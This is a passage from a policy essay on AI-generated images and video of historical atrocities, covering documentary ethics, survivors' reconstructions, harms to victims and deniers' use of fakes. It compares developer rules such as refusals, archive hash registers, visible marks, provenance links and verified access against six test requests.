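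Germans had a similar argument about history programmes on television. In *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, Warkus (2026) criticised an AI-generated tavern scene set in Boston in 1773, from the ZDF series *Terra X*. He thinks viewers learn more from such footage about popular culture than about the events. He also objected to moving pictures of Silke Maier-Witt, a former member of the Red Army Faction, that nobody ever filmed. One reader saw no difference, replying that producers used to hire underpaid amateurs for such scenes.

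Viewers can usually recognise an actor in a costume as an actor, but generated footage can pass for a record of the event, and later film-makers may reuse it as one. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) explains that documentaries build on earlier documentaries, so an undisclosed fake in one can undermine those that follow. Even a disclosed fake can mislead. OpenAI introduced Sora with a clip it called "Historical Footage", which showed a town in the California Gold Rush. KQED's *How AI Could Ruin Documentary Film by Polluting the Truth* points out that the town had no women, children or people who weren't white, and that its stream was free of the pollution that mining caused.

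The Archival Producers Alliance, a volunteer group of more than 300 producers and researchers, has proposed guidelines for using generative AI in documentaries rather than rejecting it. PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists their four principles: the value of primary sources, transparency, legal considerations and the ethics of depicting real people. Rachel Antell, one of the group's directors, told From the Heart Productions that a film "becomes part of the historical record", so undisclosed synthetic images could muddy history permanently.

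Film-makers do not always follow such advice. In 2023 the Alliance complained about undisclosed AI versions of historical voices and "fake newspaper articles", according to the Oman Observer. A year later, as the group was presenting its draft guidelines, 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* reported that a true-crime film had added fake images to the record. Steven Soderbergh, by contrast, announced his own use of AI images in his 2026 documentary about John Lennon's last interview. "I'm like my own whistleblower", he said, according to PetaPixel's *Steven Soderbergh Confirms Use of AI Images* (2026).

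The comparison with film therefore weakens the case for banning invented scenes and strengthens the case for disclosing them, both to viewers and to anyone who later reuses the footage.

### Wrongs to the dead and the living

A false picture of an atrocity can wrong people even if it misleads nobody. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) quotes the Auschwitz Memorial's objection to the "90's History" portraits as "digital inventions, often stylized or sanitized". Spammers also wronged a living person when they made up a childhood for Peter Kraus, the retired obstetrician in Queensland. In their open letter, the Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte and the other signatories asked for survivors and their descendants to be protected from strangers who exploit their life stories for profit.

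False pictures may also help people who deny atrocities, because deniers can use a fake as a reason to dismiss genuine photographs. This concern extends to current wars. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) open *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* with the strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and argue that generative AI lets every side replace documented reality with "permanent doubt".

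Developers could answer that a generator only makes the image and that the harm comes from the context. The girl on the tricycle, for example, became a fake victim only because of her caption. A caption can also turn a genuine photograph into a lie, as the German propaganda office's caption did with the Mogilev pictures. On this view, the person who posts the image is at fault, and the platform is the right place to stop it.

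This is true of many fakes, including most of the sentimental camp scenes on Facebook. But a developer sees the user's request as well as the finished image, and some requests make clear that the result will falsify history. Examples are a request to add a smile to a portrait from the S-21 prison, or to show happy, well-fed prisoners in Auschwitz. The objection is therefore a good reason to base rules on users' requests, rather than to have no rules.

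Request filters would still miss errors that users didn't ask for. Makhortykh and his colleague Elizaveta Kuznetsova use the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for false accounts that AI systems produce in answer to ordinary questions. A pupil who asks for a picture of a camp may get one in which the prisoners look too healthy, and only testing the generated images will reveal the error.

### Survivors who want pictures

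Many survivors and their families reject generated images, but others have asked for them, particularly when no photographs exist. In 2023 the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn released *Exhibit A-i*, 134 AI-generated images of the detention camps on Nauru and Manus Island, where Australia sent asylum seekers who arrived by boat. Journalists and photographers mostly could not enter the camps. ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* reports that designers worked from 32 witness statements and 300 hours of interviews, then revised their drafts with survivors. The statements came from a defunct class action, and the firm wanted to preserve them because courts usually destroy their records after seven years.

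One survivor, whom the journal calls Arina, spent 15 months on Nauru. She had trouble sleeping while she worked on the pictures, and she cried for two hours after seeing the first drafts. Her reaction persuaded her that the images should go with her story.

Nineteen Holocaust survivors in Israel made similar pictures with Chasdei Naomi, a charity that supports them. PetaPixel's *Holocaust Survivors use AI to Generate ‘Photos’ of Their Memories* (2023) reports that the pictures were exhibited on International Holocaust Remembrance Day. One of them was made by Ehudith Bracha Serchook, 86, whose family fled Odesa in 1941. According to Thai PBS World's *Holocaust survivors use AI imagery to keep stories alive*, she lost a sandal and so missed her place on a passenger ship that was bombed shortly afterwards, events no camera could have recorded as she saw them.

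Artists in Latin America have made images of people missing from the historical record. *Snapshots of What Might Have Been*, by Bañuelos Capistrán, describes the Argentine project IAbuelas, which uses photographs of parents who disappeared under the 1976–1983 dictatorship to imagine their stolen babies as adults. On the Mexican island of Janitzio, the artist Rogelio Séptimo combined AI with Indigenous Purépecha practices to visualise ancestors of whom no photographs exist, according to TecScience.

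Others find such pictures intolerable. In *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, Ginsburg (2026) attacked Germany's Social Democrats for creating a talking AI version of a woman the Nazis had persecuted, and called it a sacrilege. In *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Forgione and Mahadinah (2026) warn that a missing person's reconstructed face can shock the family and may be pure speculation. They add that AI training data contains too many white faces, so the reconstructions may misrepresent everyone else.

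The artist Sara Oscar ran into this problem when she tried to recreate a 1974 scene of a pregnant Thai woman in a Bangkok airport car park. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney, she describes the results as a "statistical mean of racial stereotypes". She stopped treating the image as a picture of the past and used it to start conversations.

Control over the story explains much of this disagreement. Arina could correct the drafts, while Kraus learned about his portrait from a fact-checker. But consent has limits, because a survivor who reconstructs a massacre also depicts neighbours whose families may object.

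The method could also change the witness's memory. An interviewer who collects a memory, shows the person a realistic picture of it and asks for corrections is doing something similar to what Kimberley Wade did with the balloon photographs, except that this event really happened. The survivor might later remember details that came only from the picture. Nobody seems to have tested this with survivors. Interviewers can reduce the risk by recording the full testimony before they generate any pictures, which would also help a court that has to decide years later what the witness originally said.

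A developer that allows survivors' pictures, such as those in *Exhibit A-i*, also has to decide whether a government may make its own. The ABA Journal article raises the question of what would happen if officials used AI to show a less harrowing version of the camps. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist, told its writer that the same technology "can also be used to perpetuate lies".

### Other tools and open models

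Developers can act before anyone has seen a picture, which neither an archive nor a platform can do. However, someone refused by one company can go to another, or download an open-weight video model, such as Alibaba's Wan 2.1, and run it without the company's filters. Sacchi and colleagues needed only a home photo program to add their crowd to the Tank Man photograph. If refusals only move determined users to other tools, the burden falls mostly on honest users.

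An extra step may well put off some of the people behind most of the Facebook posts, who work for small sums and publish up to 50 times a day, though it won't stop determined propagandists. At least a few of the people behind the posts use the big companies' products. When Summers checked the supposed portrait of Regina Zielinski with Google's Gemini, it identified the picture as AI-generated. Gemini's check looks mainly for Google's own watermark, so a Google tool had probably made or edited the picture.

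Nobody knows how typical this is. Only 14 of the 100 posts in Possin's collection carried a watermark from an AI provider. The others may have come from open models or lost their watermarks. A developer's rules can achieve more if a larger share of fakes comes from commercial products.

### Six requests

The following requests test how each rule would work in practice:

1. A user uploads the Tank Man photograph and asks for realistic crowds along the avenue.
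2. A woman uploads the camp registration photograph of her grandfather, gives his name and asks for natural colours.
3. A museum uploads a photograph of a First World War battle and asks for a ten-second animation.
4. Survivors of a massacre that nobody photographed describe it, name neighbours they saw die and ask for a realistic picture.
5. A user asks for a video of well-fed prisoners enjoying a summer afternoon in a concentration camp.
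6. A cartoonist uploads the Tank Man photograph and asks for giant rubber ducks in place of the tanks, like a joke that Chinese internet users shared in 2013.

A good rule would stop the crowd and the comfortable camp and allow the other four, preferably with a notice. This is a judgement. People who agree with Castillo would refuse the animation, and the families of the murdered neighbours might refuse the reconstruction. Colouring a portrait is less controversial than adding a smile, and the Auschwitz Memorial itself worked with the Brazilian artist Marina Amaral to colour prisoners' photographs.

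### Rules that refuse requests

The simplest rule is to **refuse all atrocity scenes**. A program that sorts requests into categories, called a classifier, would check the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished frames, much as existing filters check for gore. It would stop most videos that show comfortable life in concentration camps, but a user could get around it by leaving out the word "camp" and asking for cheerful men in striped clothes playing football behind a fence. It would probably allow the Tiananmen picture with the added crowd, because that picture contains no violence.

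The rule's worst error is that it blocks testimony. It would have prevented *Exhibit A-i*, and it would also stop the massacre survivors from making pictures that could show something no archive holds. Somebody would also have to decide which events count as atrocities. Governments dispute many of them, and some would try to influence a company's list.

Another rule would be to **refuse realistic edits of registered archival photographs**. Archives would give the developer a register of the photographs' perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, and platforms already use the method to find known images of child sexual abuse. The generator would compare the hash of each upload with the register and refuse a realistic edit if it found a match.

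This rule would block the edit that added a crowd at Tiananmen, but it would also block the rubber ducks, the granddaughter's colourised photograph and the museum's animation of a photograph it may own. It would stop a psychologist from repeating the Tiananmen experiment with current tools. Users could get round the rule by describing the scene in words, and it would not stop images of invented prisoners, which have no original to register.

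A narrower version could allow colouring and cleaning but forbid adding or removing people. Even enhancement would need care. In January 2026, according to the International Documentary Association, somebody used enhancement to turn blurry footage of a Minneapolis shooting into an apparently clear photograph that showed distorted limbs.

A developer could also **refuse requests that name victims**, checking names against databases such as Yad Vashem's. This would protect the people whom the "90's History" page used, but only if the user types the name. Spammers can ask for "a Jewish girl in 1930s Berlin" and add the name in the caption. Likewise, a request for a man in a red bandana rescuing people from a burning tower would produce Welles Crowther without naming him. The rule would also block requests from the granddaughter and the survivors, who have the best reasons to use names, and requests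 naming living people who share a victim's name. An exception for relatives would remove some of these errors, but the developer would have to verify family relationships.

### Rules that change the result

Developers could put a **permanent visible mark** on every realistic historical picture. Its wording matters because specific corrections work better than vague ones. "AI reconstruction. No photograph of this event exists" would give viewers more information than a company logo. This rule alone would allow all six requests, including the video of the comfortable camp, which would be unacceptable even with a mark.

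No mark is permanent either, because users can crop or paint over it. Relying on publishers to label the images is riskier still. The *Exhibit A-i* website and book made clear that AI had produced the images, but the images themselves were unmarked. When the *Guardian* republished them, it identified them as AI-generated but also put camera icons beneath them and called them "photographs" in the captions. Farid told ABA Journal that leaving the images unmarked was a mistake.

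**Signed origin data with a link to the original** would help more with edited photographs. If an upload matched the archives' register, the generator would record in the new file that it was an edit of a known photograph and link to the archive's copy. Anyone who opened the data on the Tank Man photograph with an added crowd could then see the original, with its empty avenue. A screenshot would lose the data unless a watermark led back to it, and few people would look at the data. Invented scenes have no original, but survivors could link their reconstructions to their recorded testimony.

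A third approach is to produce **only stylised pictures**, such as drawings or blurred impressions, of any event since the invention of photography. The Barcelona project *Synthetic Memories* provides some support. According to the project, its interviewers turn a person's description into a prompt, and the person then corrects the picture and keeps a print. Pau Garcia, who runs the project, prefers old, flawed image models. "If you make something super-realistic, people focus on details that were not there," he says in PetaPixel's *This ‘Photo’ Was Made From an 84-Year-Old Woman’s Memory* (2024). He fears that companies will retire those models, so a developer could help by keeping them available.

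An artist who trained image generators on nearly 35,000 war-related photographs made a similar choice. The pictures in Virginia Quarterly Review's *Silent Hero* are abstract or nightmarish and do not serve as visual evidence of what happened.

However, the survivors in the Australian project wanted realism, and a drawing would not help a granddaughter who wants to see her grandfather in colour. A cartoon that shows a camp as comfortable would still trivialise the crime. The rule would also affect investigators, who use 3D scans and photographs to rebuild scenes with precise measurements. Evan Grothjan of Situ Studio told the International Documentary Association that AI now produces such models from less input, and asked whether the added subjectivity matters. Investigators could keep some realism by showing guesses in a different colour from measurements.

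### Rules about users and developers

**Verified access** would reserve realistic atrocity scenes and edits of registered photographs for museums, teachers and film-makers who had proved their identity. The museum would get its animation, and the psychologist could run the experiment. The cartoonist and the granddaughter would be refused, as would survivors without an organisation that the developer recognises. A state museum might pass the check easily even if its government denies a massacre.

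The documentary cases show that professionals are not always honest, so access would need conditions. The Alliance's guidelines could supply some, such as telling the audience which images are generated. The International Documentary Association's *AI and the Law* (2026) notes that non-fiction film still has few standards for using or disclosing AI.

Finally, developers could **publish test results and answer complaints**. Before each release, a company would run a fixed set of ordinary and hateful prompts in several languages and publish how often its product refused, falsified the scene or got it right. Historians would have to judge the results. Memorials and families could report a picture or clip, and the company would check whether its product had made it, block similar requests and reply by a set date. They would also need a tool to find out which company's product made it. King's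 estate got an answer from OpenAI without such a system, but few families could.

Forgione and Mahadinah recommend that memorial projects consult local victims' groups and assess the effects on human rights before using AI. A developer could do the same before releasing a new video model, because complaints come only after somebody has seen the image.

### Results on the six requests

The table shows what each rule would do if the developer applied only that rule and it worked as intended. Wrong results are in bold.

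| Rule | Tiananmen crowd | Coloured portrait | Battle animation | Survivors' reconstruction | Comfortable camp | Rubber ducks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse atrocity scenes | **Made** | **Refused** | Made | **Refused** | Refused | Made |
| Refuse edits of registered photographs | Refused | **Refused** | **Refused** | Made | **Made** | **Refused** |
| Refuse named victims | **Made** | **Refused** | Made | **Refused** | **Made** | Made |
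| Visible mark | **Made, marked** | Made, marked | Made, marked | Made, marked | **Made, marked** | Made, marked |
| Signed data and link | **Made, linked** | Made, linked | Made, linked | Made, signed | **Made, signed** | Made, linked |
| Stylised pictures only | Drawing | **Drawing** | **Drawing** | Drawing | **Drawing** | Drawing |
| Verified access | Refused | **Refused** | Made | **Refused** | Refused | **Refused** |
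| Test results and complaints | **Made** | Made | Made | Made | **Made** | Made |

Counting errors is a misleading way to compare the rules. Marks, signed data and complaints score best, with two wrong results each, but having no rule would score the same because four of the six requests are harmless. The table also doesn't show that a mark or link reduces the harm of the Tiananmen crowd. Some errors are more serious than others. Refusing the cartoonist's ducks prevents a joke, while refusing a survivor's request may leave them with no way to show what happened.

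The best rule depends largely on how often people make each kind of request. If 90 of every 100 uploads of registered photographs were for repairs, colouring or jokes, a company that refused them all would block 90 harmless pictures to stop 10 misleading ones. Only the companies can know the proportion, which is a good reason to make them publish their refusal figures.

A combination of rules would work better than any single rule. The developer could use the archives' register to attach a link and a specific notice, and refuse only those edits that a viewer could mistake for the original record, such as the crowd edit. It could separately refuse requests to make a camp look pleasant. Teachers would lose little, since they can show the film that the SS forced prisoners at Theresienstadt to make in 1944, which is authentic propaganda with the same message. The developer would allow the other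 four requests and mark the resulting images. A classifier would sometimes confuse a joke with a forgery, so users would need a way to appeal its decisions to a person.

### If the memory evidence changed

If a good experiment found that people forget altered pictures of famous events within a week and return to their earlier beliefs, developers would have little reason to refuse to add a crowd to the Tiananmen photo. The extra bystanders don't insult any victim, and the main worry is that people will get the event wrong. Links to the originals would still help historians, but developers could no longer defend a refusal by saying it protects viewers' memories.

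The case against the comfortable camp and against strangers inventing faces for named victims would hardly change if such images did not affect memory. Both rest on respect for people who suffered and on the wishes of survivors and relatives. Kraus's complaint would be just as strong if every reader of the post had soon forgotten him. Nor would a label that fully corrected viewers' beliefs answer it, because he never agreed to the picture.

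An experiment that found large and lasting effects would strengthen the case for stopping the crowd. It would also raise doubts about the museum's depiction of the battle and the survivors' reconstruction, because a picture made in good faith can implant a wrong detail as easily as one made to deceive. Respect for the dead gives no clear answer in those two cases. It may count in favour of the survivors' request and against animating soldiers who died in the battle, and families may disagree about both.

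The argument about deniers depends on whether the spread of fakes leads people to reject genuine photographs, and so far the evidence on this is mostly individual cases. If fakes do have this effect, the argument will apply to realistic reconstructions by survivors as well as to spam, which is why Farid advised even supporters of such reconstructions to "tread lightly".
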